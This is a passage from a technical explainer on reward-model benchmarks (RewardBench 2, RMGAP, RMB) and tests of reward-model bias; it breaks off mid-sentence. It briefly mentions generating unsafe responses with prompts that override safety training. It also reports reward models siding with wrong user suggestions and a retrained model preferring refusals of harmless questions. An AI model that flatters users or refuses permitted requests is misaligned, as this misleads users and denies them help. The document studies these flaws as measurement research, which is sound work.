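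The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should at least partly decline. Most recent models decline them, so the researchers got many of the wrong responses from weaker or deliberately unguarded models, or by using prompts that override a model's safety training. Each item has one response that declines and three that comply. A reward model that always favoured refusals would therefore score very well on this domain, whereas the harmless requests in the original RewardBench can expose that bias.

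### How the Ties score works

A Ties item provides the yardstick that a pair lacks for the size of a gap, because the differences among equally good answers show how much the model's scores vary for no good reason. The score combines two checks:

1. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong answer.
2. The gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

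In the two invented sets below, the gap is the lowest score for a right answer minus the highest score for a wrong answer. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the right answers.

| Right answers | Wrong answer | Gap | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 | passes both checks |
| 4.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 | right order, but the margin fails |

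Malik and colleagues describe the domain score as a weighted combination of the two checks, but their paper doesn't give the weights. The second set gets credit only for order. Adding a constant to all the scores in a set, or multiplying them all by ten, changes neither result, so the checks work for reward models that score on very different scales.

The margin check matters because the sizes of the score gaps would affect the trained policy. Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives all four answers the same probability and β is 1. With the first set of scores, the policy would give the three right answers 40%, 29% and 22% of the time and the wrong one 9%. With the second set, it would give the right answers 79%, 11% and 6% of the time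 and the wrong one 4%. The second policy makes fewer mistakes, but it gives the same right answer about four times out of five.

Passing the margin check shows that the scores push a policy more strongly towards a right answer than towards a particular one, but it does not fully protect variety. If β were 0.1, the first set of scores would also lead to a policy that gave one answer 95% of the time.

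A developer can directly instruct an LLM judge to behave this way. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), which studies how to improve a model's written instructions, starts its RewardBench 2 judge with a rule to score correct answers close together and save large gaps for errors.

Some published Ties results leave out the margin. *VERA* (2026), a study of LLM judges, has its judges select an answer and warns that its Ties scores, and any average that includes them, are not comparable with the official results. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that written grading criteria raised a Qwen3-32B judge's Ties score from 56.86% to 82.35%. Those figures match 58 and 84 out of 102 prompts, which suggests that they are simple pass rates instead of weighted scores.

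### The 2025 results

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. In the figures Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected, ArmoRM fell from 90.4 to 66.5 and GPT-4o from 86.7 to 64.9. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a RewardBench 2 score of 45.5 for Starling-RM-34B, the early leader on RewardBench.

The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only a small part of ArmoRM's drop. A model that always picked the right answer on 81% of the prompts and picked at random on the rest would score about 90% on pairs and 86% on sets of four. Most of the drop must have other causes, such as harder prompts and more plausible wrong answers.

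The table shows six of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
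| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The Skywork model came first overall, but Gemini beat it by 12 points on Math, and LMUnit beat it on Factuality and Ties. INF-ORM and Claude had the same average, though INF-ORM did better on Safety and Focus, and Claude on Factuality and Math. Precise instruction following was the weakest domain for all six models. It has few prompts, so Skywork's 4.4-point lead over Gemini in that domain amounts to seven prompts. Land and Bikel's audit later found label errors in the benchmark and an anomaly in the Skywork model's results.

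### Two chances for LLM judges

For each LLM judge, the leaderboard shows the better of two results, one from a prompt to pick the best of four responses and one from a prompt to rate each response from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues allow both because researchers have not settled on the best way to prompt a judge. Taking the better result gives judges a slight advantage over scalar models, which get only one attempt. Even if the two prompts worked equally well, the better of two noisy results would tend to be a little too high.

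Judges often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point if the right response ties for the top rating with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. A judge that rated every response 7 would score 25%, the same as guessing. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts any tie for first place as a failure, so the same judge would score zero, and results under the two rules are not interchangeable.

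Some prompts in the Ties domain have 20 or more answers, too many to show a judge at once. The benchmark's code always has the judge rate each answer separately in this domain, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A coarse rating scale can help the judge here. If the judge gives every right answer a 10, the spread among right answers is zero, and it passes both checks as long as it rates every wrong answer lower.

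### What base models and training data change

Leaderboard models differ in so many ways that it is rarely clear from their scores why one does well at something. Malik and colleagues therefore trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They used the Tulu collection, which has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection, which has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best model for some of the combinations. Tulu 3 8B SFT is a chat model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

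| Base model | Data | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 63.5 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 57.5 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | both | 68.2 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 60.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | both | 73.3 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
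| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | both | 72.8 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | both | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 |

The choice of training data had large effects on scores in some domains. On the Tulu base, switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised Focus by 22 points and Safety by 7, but lowered Factuality by 11. For every base model trained on both datasets together and on at least one alone, the combination gave the best average score.

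The base model mattered more for Math. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a Llama model ten times its size, which fits Qwen's strength in mathematics. The effect of model size also varied by domain. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 8-billion one by 7 points on Factuality, 8 on Math and 12 on Ties, but slightly lower in the other three domains.

The training a base model receives before it becomes a reward model also affects its scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu 3 8B models were all built from the same pretrained model. Trained on both datasets, a reward model built directly on that pretrained model averaged 64.9, those built on three Tulu versions averaged 68.2 to 68.7, and the one built on Llama Instruct averaged 72.8. On Safety, the score fell from 89.8 with the first Tulu version to 86.0 with the next, which had also been trained on preferences.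 Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Tulu chat models.

These are the best results from several training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. On precise instruction following, a difference of 1.3 points amounts to two prompts. The 22-point change on Focus is far too large to be chance. Developers have usually trained reward models on their data only once, so that the models don't memorise it, but in these runs two passes worked best for eight of the eighteen combinations of base model and data.

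The base model can influence which answers a reward model prefers, as well as how accurate it is. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight, but a benchmark with responses from only one family could favour reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 language models.

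### Scores in 2026 and the domains that remain hard

By mid-2026, other systems had passed Skywork, the 2025 leader. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork's 84.1 as the second-highest score in its comparison. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that an LLM judge scored higher overall than Skywork. The judge combines grading criteria, an overall rating and programs that check whether a response obeys the prompt's constraints.

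In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved LLM judges without retraining them. For each domain, they gave a language model 100 benchmark items with the official answers and had it write a judging guide. They then gave the judge that guide before each new item. The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on the remaining items, with and without the guides, alongside the Skywork model's official results. It omits Ties, which Yue and colleagues did not test.

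| Model | Average of five | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guides | 86.8 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |

The guides raised the Safety score by 28 points without changing the model. DeepSeek could evidently already recognise a refusal but lacked the benchmark's criteria for when to prefer one. An LLM judge can therefore score poorly because it applies a different standard, even if its judgement is sound. Some of the improvement comes from following this benchmark's conventions and may not carry over to other tests.

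The guided judge was still weakest at precise instruction following. Its score of 76.1% there has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, because setting aside 100 items left only 60 prompts for testing. The same paper prints 89.89% in this domain for another guided judge, Rubric-ARM-8B, but that must be a misprint, because the average in that row works out only with 58.89%.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge using learned grading criteria scored 81.9% on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1% for Skywork in the paper's own test. On Safety, however, the judge scored 72.4% and Skywork 96.7%. Scalar models can still do very poorly on precise instructions. *Poolwise* (October 2026) reports that Skywork's Qwen3-8B model scored 49% in this domain, compared with 94% on Safety and 96% on Focus.

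The labels in this domain come from programs that check whether a response follows the instruction, so a judge that can run such programs has an advantage over one that only reads the text. Math and Factuality also leave room for improvement, since the stronger systems mostly score in the 80s. But these comparisons used models such as Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the strongest language models of late 2026 may do better.

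Overall scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can average results differently. *Auto-Rubric* reports an overall score of 82.3% for its improved judge, with every prompt weighted equally. Averaging the judge's six domain scores, as the official leaderboard does, gives 79.4%.

An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. In *VERA*, further training on other judges' verdicts and human votes, with no specific safety objective, cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's Safety score from 81.4% to 50.4%. Its overall average fell only from 66.9% to 65.2% because its scores in the other five domains improved. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, Safety fell by 24 points while the average rose slightly.

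## RMGAP: the same responses scored as pairs, as sets of four and under rewording

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 differ in their prompts and responses as well as in item format, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the format matters. *RMGAP*, from May 2026, scores the same four responses both as pairs and as a set of four, then rewords the prompt to see whether the model's ranking changes.

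### Four responses and twelve prompts

RMGAP has 1,097 instances: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety. Each starts from a prompt in an existing dataset. A language model answers the prompt in four styles, keeping the core content the same. Each style combines settings on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response fits best. A model then rewords each new prompt twice, so an instance has 4 responses and 12 prompts.

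The paper prints one instance in full, on the meaning of "armed robbery".

| Situation in the prompt | Intended response |
|---|---|
| The user is drafting documents for a criminal case and needs a precise definition | two formal sentences |
| The user has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop | a long, chatty explanation |
| The user has never heard of it and wants the basics without jargon | a short, informal explanation |
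| The user wants a detailed legal analysis | a long, formal account |

Each response is the right answer to three of the twelve prompts and a wrong answer to the other nine. A model with a fixed style preference, such as for long or formal answers, ranks the four responses in the same order for every prompt, so it gets exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. Those scores are no better than guessing, and only a model that takes the prompt into account can beat them.

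Two language models rated the quality of the responses and how strongly each prompt favoured its intended response, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. Programs checked the mathematics answers and the code, so that correctness would not affect the ranking. People inspected a random 20% of the instances. The safety prompts are all harmless questions that sound alarming, and the designers removed any instance with a refusal, so a good safety score on RMGAP doesn't show that a model can recognise a dangerous answer.

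### Three measures

The first two measures are **pairwise accuracy**, the share of pairs that a model passes, and **best-of-four accuracy**, the share of sets of four that it passes. Each prompt gives three pairs and one set of four, all with the intended response as the chosen one.

The third, **ranking consistency**, is the share of prompts for which the model ranks all four responses in the same order under the original wording and both paraphrases. There are 24 possible orders, so random rankings would all match for 1 prompt in 576.

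Consistency doesn't depend on the labels, and a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. RMGAP's two DPO models got only about 55% of pairs right, but they kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of groups. High consistency is therefore a good sign only in a model that is also accurate.

### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

*RMGAP* covers 24 combinations of model and judging method. The table shows six of them, averaged over the four domains.

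| Model | How it judges | Pairs | Sets of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar score | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | ranks the four in a list | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ranks the four in a list | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | probability of answering "yes, this is good" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
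| DeepSeek-V3.2 | rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters and Qwen3-235B has 235 billion. Their accuracy is practically the same, since differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points on 1,097 instances could easily be chance. But when the prompt was reworded, Skywork kept its ranking in 58% of groups and Qwen in only 16%.

The consistency measure is very strict because it also counts changes in the order of the three wrong responses, which have no correct order. A judge that always put the right response first and ordered the rest at random would score about 3%. Qwen's 16% therefore doesn't mean that its first choice changed in most groups. Only the first choice matters for best-of-N sampling, and the paper doesn't report how often it changed.

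Rewording may not be the only cause of the changes. RMGAP shuffles the responses before a judge ranks them, so a position-sensitive judge could change its ranking even if the wording stayed the same. This doesn't affect scalar models, which score one response at a time. Some paraphrases also change the tone. The no-jargon prompt about armed robbery opens with "Hey, could you explain", while both paraphrases start with "Please describe", which makes an informal answer a slightly worse fit.

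A stable average doesn't show that a judge is consistent either, because many individual verdicts could reverse and largely cancel out. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reworded the judge's instructions instead of the user's prompt. Three small Llama 3 models, ranking RewardBench 2 responses in a list, together averaged 21.9% with one version of the instructions, 18.2% with another and 19.2% with a third. These averages don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

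The two leading models on RMGAP were also weakest in different areas. Skywork scored lowest on reasoning, with 65.9% of pairs ranked correctly, and Qwen's list rankings scored lowest on writing, with 65.6%. The paper suggests that mathematics and code leave little room for differences in style, and that the long writing responses, which average 1,454 tokens, distract judges, but it doesn't test either explanation.

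### From pairs to sets of four

The best models' accuracy falls from 70% on pairs to 49% on sets of four. *RMGAP* concludes that current reward models can't reliably pick the best response from several candidates. But most of the drop would be expected from the pair score, as the following calculations, which are not from the paper, illustrate.

All three comparisons in a set use the same score for the intended response, so an error in that score helps or hurts the model in all three. If the comparisons were independent, a model that got 70% of pairs right would pass about 34% of sets (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

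A simple model takes this into account. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus random noise from a normal distribution, with the same spread for all four responses. The intended response is better than the other three by d, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With φ for the normal density and Φ for the cumulative probability,

chance of winning one pair = Φ(d / √2) = 0.70, so d ≈ 0.74

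chance of beating all three = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + d)³ dz ≈ 0.47

Here z is the noise in the intended response's score. The intended response has a 70% chance of beating the first rival. If it does, its score is probably high, so its chance of beating the second rises to about 80%, and its chance of then beating the third to about 84%. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance of beating all three.

The observed 49% is slightly higher, probably because some prompts are easier than others. A model that was always right on 40% of the prompts and guessed on the rest would also get 70% of pairs right but would pass 55% of sets. The calculation also works for a weaker model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, which got 62.7% of pairs right. That predicts 38% on sets of four, and it scored 39.3%.

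For these models, the set score adds little to the pair score. This is expected, because RMGAP calculates both accuracies from the same scores or the same ranking and never has a judge compare just two responses. Part of the 21-point fall comes from the lower chance of guessing a set correctly.

A reward model with a particular kind of flaw can score much higher on pairs than on sets of four. If a model always ranked the longest response first but otherwise put the intended response above the rest, it would get every pair right when the longest response was the intended one, and two pairs out of three otherwise, for a pair accuracy of 75%. On sets of four it would score 25%, the same as guessing. In general, a model with a pair accuracy of 70% can score anywhere from 10% to 70% on sets of four. A set score well below the predicted 47% would be a reason to check whether the model consistently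 ranks one kind of wrong response first.

### How the answer method changes a judge's score

On RMGAP, how a judge gave its answer could matter more than its size. Qwen3-235B scored 11.7 points higher on pairs when it ranked the four responses than when it rated each one. The far smaller Qwen2.5-7B also beat Qwen3-235B's ratings, by 8.7 points. It answered yes or no to whether a response was good, and the response's score was the log-probability of "yes", which rarely produces a tie.

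Ties probably explain much of the difference. RMGAP gives credit only if the intended response scores strictly higher, so equal ratings count as errors. When rating responses from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B got 43.8% of pairs right and Llama-3.1-8B got 30.0%. A judge that ignored the prompt and never gave equal ratings would get exactly 50%. Scoring 30% requires either many ties or a systematic preference for responses that don't fit the prompt, and many ties are more plausible. If Llama tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score 30%, or 50% if each tie earned half a point. The paper doesn't report how many ratings were equal, so this is an inference.

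RMGAP's instructions may also lead to ties. Their rating criteria are relevance, factuality and helpfulness, and don't include tone or the intended reader. The four responses have the same core content by design, so a judge that followed the instructions literally could reasonably give them all an 8. Yue and colleagues' judging guides helped on RewardBench 2, so instructions that mentioned the reader might raise scores on RMGAP too.

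*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* compares three ways of judging on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2, excluding the Safety and Ties subsets. It counts ties and badly formatted answers as failures. The small models have up to 8 billion parameters, and the medium ones have 12 to 32 billion.

| Judges | Rating each response | Ranking a list | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 small models | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
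| 6 medium models | 23.4 | 30.1 | 33.9 |

All three averages for small models are below the 25% expected from guessing. No method was best for every judge. On Factuality, Qwen3-14B scored 44.3% with ratings and 7.6% with lists, whereas Gemma 3 12B scored 18.5% with ratings and 35.2% with lists. Qwen3-14B's low score with lists suggests that many of its answers were unusable. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may have cut some off before the verdict.

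The same problem appears with human labels. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 response pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. An annotator wrote a criterion for each pair, such as whether a description follows the order of events, and three annotators labelled the pair by it. Gemma-3-4B scored 66.61% when it compared the two responses directly and 37.61% when it rated them separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 71.60% to 53.30%, and the other four models tested fell by 18 to 20 points.

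These judges saw both responses together in direct comparison but only one at a time when rating, so when rating they could not compare the responses and were also more likely to tie. The direct comparison figures are averages of two settings, one that allows "tie" as an answer and one that leaves out tied pairs. Guessing would score a third in the first and a half in the second, or about 42% on average. If the rating scores are averaged the same way, Gemma's 37.61% is below guessing.

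### Pairs and best-of-N sets in RMB

*RMB* had combined pairs with best-of-N sets in 2024, using prompts people typed into chatbots. It covers 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as translation and coding, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy and self-harm. Fourteen language models supplied the responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features of a good response, then rated every response from 1 to 5 according to how many it had. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with human choices about three times out of four.

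A pair in RMB consists of two responses with different ratings, less than 2.5 points apart. A best-of-N item has one winner and at least two responses with lower ratings. The paper's tables list 17,131 pairs and 3,786 best-of-N items. The harmlessness items test for more than refusals, because if two responses are equally safe, the one with more useful guidance gets the higher rating.

The table shows six models from the *RMB* leaderboard, as percentages.

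| Model | Type | Helpfulness: pairs | Helpfulness: best-of-N | Harmlessness: pairs | Harmlessness: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | judge | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | scalar | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 78.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | judge | 67.5 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
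| Tülu 2.5 13B | scalar | 56.2 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Across the leaderboard, best-of-N scores are about 18 points lower than pair scores. The drop is larger for judges than for scalar models (22 points against 16 on harmlessness), probably partly because RMB has a judge compare the winner with each loser in a separate call, which gives it a new chance to make a mistake each time. On helpfulness, Llama beat Tülu by 11 points on pairs but by only 1 point on best-of-N.

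The two formats ranked models almost identically on helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93, but less so on harmlessness, at 0.65. Two of the harmlessness results look like mistakes. Skywork's two critic models, which are trained to compare responses, each have the same score in both formats, 57.8% for one and 61.4% for the other. No other model on the leaderboard has equal scores, and an item that requires several wins should be harder than one that requires a single win. A copying error would explain the match and could have lowered the correlation. *RMB* instead presents the match as a sign of the models' strength at best-of-N selection.

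Best-of-N scores were also more spread out than pair scores, and in RMB's tests they generally better predicted results in use. However, RMB doesn't use identical sets of responses in its two formats, so it can't separate the effect of format as cleanly as RMGAP does.

### Machine-made preferences

Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, and each label records only which response the prompt was written to favour. That response isn't always clearly the best. For example, the safety-workshop prompt asks for the consequences of armed robbery, but the chatty response intended for it doesn't mention any, while the long formal one mentions prison sentences. A judge that put completeness above tone could reasonably choose the formal response, and RMGAP would count that as an error.

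The four styles can also be closer together than the design allows. RMGAP numbers the levels on each scale from 1 to 5, and the differences between two styles should add up to at least 8. In the printed example, the chatty response and the long formal one differ by 4 levels in formality and 2 in objectivity, a total of only 6.

These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret. The paper gives no human score on the full test, so it is unclear how far above 49% a perfect judge could score. None of the 24 configurations uses a closed commercial model, which may do better. The comparisons between judging methods are more reliable, because every method is scored against the same labels, and measuring consistency doesn't require labels.

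RMGAP also tests a narrow kind of preference. Its five scales leave out culture and personal background, and all its prompts are in English. A model could spot factual errors very well and still score poorly, because the responses differ mainly in style. But style is part of what these prompts request, so an assistant that gives teenagers a legal brief, for example, has not done what the user asked.

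Human-labelled data support the idea that models often fall back on a general preference. Jin and colleagues had judges choose between responses first without a criterion and then with one. When the correct choice under the criterion differed from the judge's original choice, accuracy was 26 points lower for GPT-4o mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the two matched. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, since the pairs a judge gets right without a criterion tend to be easier.

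Training on preference pairs with stated criteria can reduce the problem. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 74.0% as a judge on the benchmark's text pairs, excluding ties. Jin and colleagues built a scalar reward model from it, which scored 62.3% after training on general preference pairs alone and 85.8% when the training data also included 69,000 pairs with stated criteria.

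## Tests that change one feature of an answer: length, hedging, answer order and agreement with the user

A controlled-change item alters one feature of an answer and keeps the rest the same, so any change in the score comes from that feature. The four responses in an RMGAP instance differ in several aspects of style at once, so a wrong ranking doesn't show which one caused the error. Fein and colleagues used controlled-change items to test five scalar reward models for biases in length, hedging, answer order and agreement with the user. They also measured whether the models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing.

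Three of the five reward models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One is built on Llama 3.1 8B and led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the other two are built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth, from Ai2, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Most of the questions came from four multiple-choice sets: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge) and BigBench (assorted reasoning tasks).

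The table shows the form of each test, using an invented question, "Pens cost $3 each. What do four pens cost?"

| Feature | What changes | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | a short or a long correct solution, against an incorrect one | the correct solution wins equally often at either length |
| Hedging | "The answer is $12" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is $12" | direct right > hedged right > hedged wrong > direct wrong |
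| Answer order | the prompt lists $12 as option A, B, C or D | accuracy is the same in every position |
| Agreement | the user adds "I think the answer is $15" | $12 still gets the highest score |
| Likeness to a model | nothing; the test uses existing responses | likeness doesn't correlate with the score |

### Length

For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each school mathematics problem 100 times. Fein and colleagues kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) for each problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation, which raised their average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

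| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Ai2-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 84% on long solutions reflects a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models prefer short solutions. Their developers chose training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. For Ai2's model, adding explanation to a correct solution removed most of the solution's scoring advantage over a wrong one.

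The paper describes a check of the original solutions but not of the longer rewrites, so some rewrites may contain new errors that deserved lower scores. The result also may not extend beyond mathematics. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Those correlations reflect both bias and real differences in quality, but they show that a penalty on long mathematics solutions doesn't imply a penalty on long answers in general.

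### Hedging and stated confidence

Accuracy was an average of 22.6 percentage points lower when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct than when both were direct. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for Ai2-Llama, 23.1 for Skywork-Qwen 8B, 27.1 for Skywork-Llama and 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen 0.6B. The paper's text gives the average as "22.6%", but its table lists the drops in percentage points.

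Models often dropped below the guessing rate. Skywork-Llama preferred a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one on only 26.5% of school mathematics items, 43.0% of BigBench items and 46.3% of MMLU items, but on 66.8% of PlausibleQA items. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one on less than 1% of the mathematics items, although a hedge makes a wrong answer less misleading. The one exception was Ai2's model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

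Skywork-Llama preferred the direct version of the right answer for 99.7% of the MMLU questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it had ranked wrongly. Preferring a direct answer makes sense if the reward model can identify the right answer, but this preference was almost as strong when the model had failed to do so.

In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward models preferred higher stated confidence on questions the models could answer. The correlation was highest for Skywork-Llama, at 0.35, and lowest for DeBERTa, at 0.00.

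The hedging test adds one fixed phrase to a short answer, and every question has a settled answer. A hedge in a longer response might be more useful, for example by identifying which step is uncertain, but the test doesn't measure how a reward model would treat that kind of hedge.

### The order of the answer options

The order of the options inside the prompt can affect a scalar reward model, although the order of the responses can't. Fein and colleagues put the correct option in each position from A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. For example, accuracies of 84%, 76%, 72% and 64% would give a standard deviation of about 7 points.

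The paper summarises the deviations as 2 to 28%. The figures for each dataset range from 0.8 points (Skywork-Llama on MMLU) to 27.7 points (DeBERTa on school mathematics). Among newer models, the highest was 17.2 points, for Skywork-Qwen 0.6B on the same mathematics questions.

In the free-form version, the prompt lists the options in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last. DeBERTa did better when it came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed between the two positions by 24 points on mathematics but not at all on BigBench.

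Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so a large effect on them may not carry over to ordinary chat. Fein and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because a policy trained on such scores could learn to favour options by position. Shuffling the options in the prompt could also change the result of a reward model test that includes multiple-choice questions.

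### Agreement with the user

For the agreement test, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the prompt and checked whether the suggested answer scored highest.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% |
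| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Ai2-Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Ai2's model almost always ranked the user's suggestion first when it was right, but also did so more than half the time when it was wrong. DeBERTa's results are harder to interpret because it originally ranked the right answer first on all of these questions, yet ranked a different one first 40% of the time after the user endorsed the right answer. Some of its original correct rankings were probably due to chance and could have changed with any change to the prompt, so the 63% overstates the effect of the user's opinion.

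### Likeness to a particular model's writing

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a given language model,

likeness = its log-probability per byte − the median log-probability per byte under the other nine

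Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that every model finds predictable. The correlations between likeness and reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value for each reward model. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in score rankings associated with likeness, and this share was about 1% on average. The strongest correlation, between Skywork-Qwen 0.6B's scores and likeness to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 0.37, or about 14% of the variation.

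All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output, including the two built on Llama, so the pattern isn't just a preference for the reward model's own family. The responses weren't rewritten to change only this resemblance, so the higher scores may reflect quality rather than bias, since text typical of a more capable model may be better. Skywork-Llama's scores correlated negatively with resemblance to two older Llama 2 chat models, which also fits this explanation.

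### When length or agreement is a good reason to prefer an answer

A longer answer may cover more of the question, include a needed warning or explain a step the user would otherwise miss. Fein and colleagues therefore allow a reward model to consider length, as long as length alone doesn't make it rank a wrong answer above a right one. A model can pass the test and still prefer a concise solution to a wordy one, or a detailed history of a war to a single sentence about it.

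Removing every preference for length could make a reward model worse. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model to rely less on style, it became more likely to prefer a short refusal over a full answer to a harmless question.

Agreement is obviously right when the user is right, and it can also be reasonable when the reward model is unsure. Suppose a model gives answer B a 60% chance of being correct, C 20%, and A and D 10% each. A user who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to pick any wrong answer, suggests C. The probabilities become

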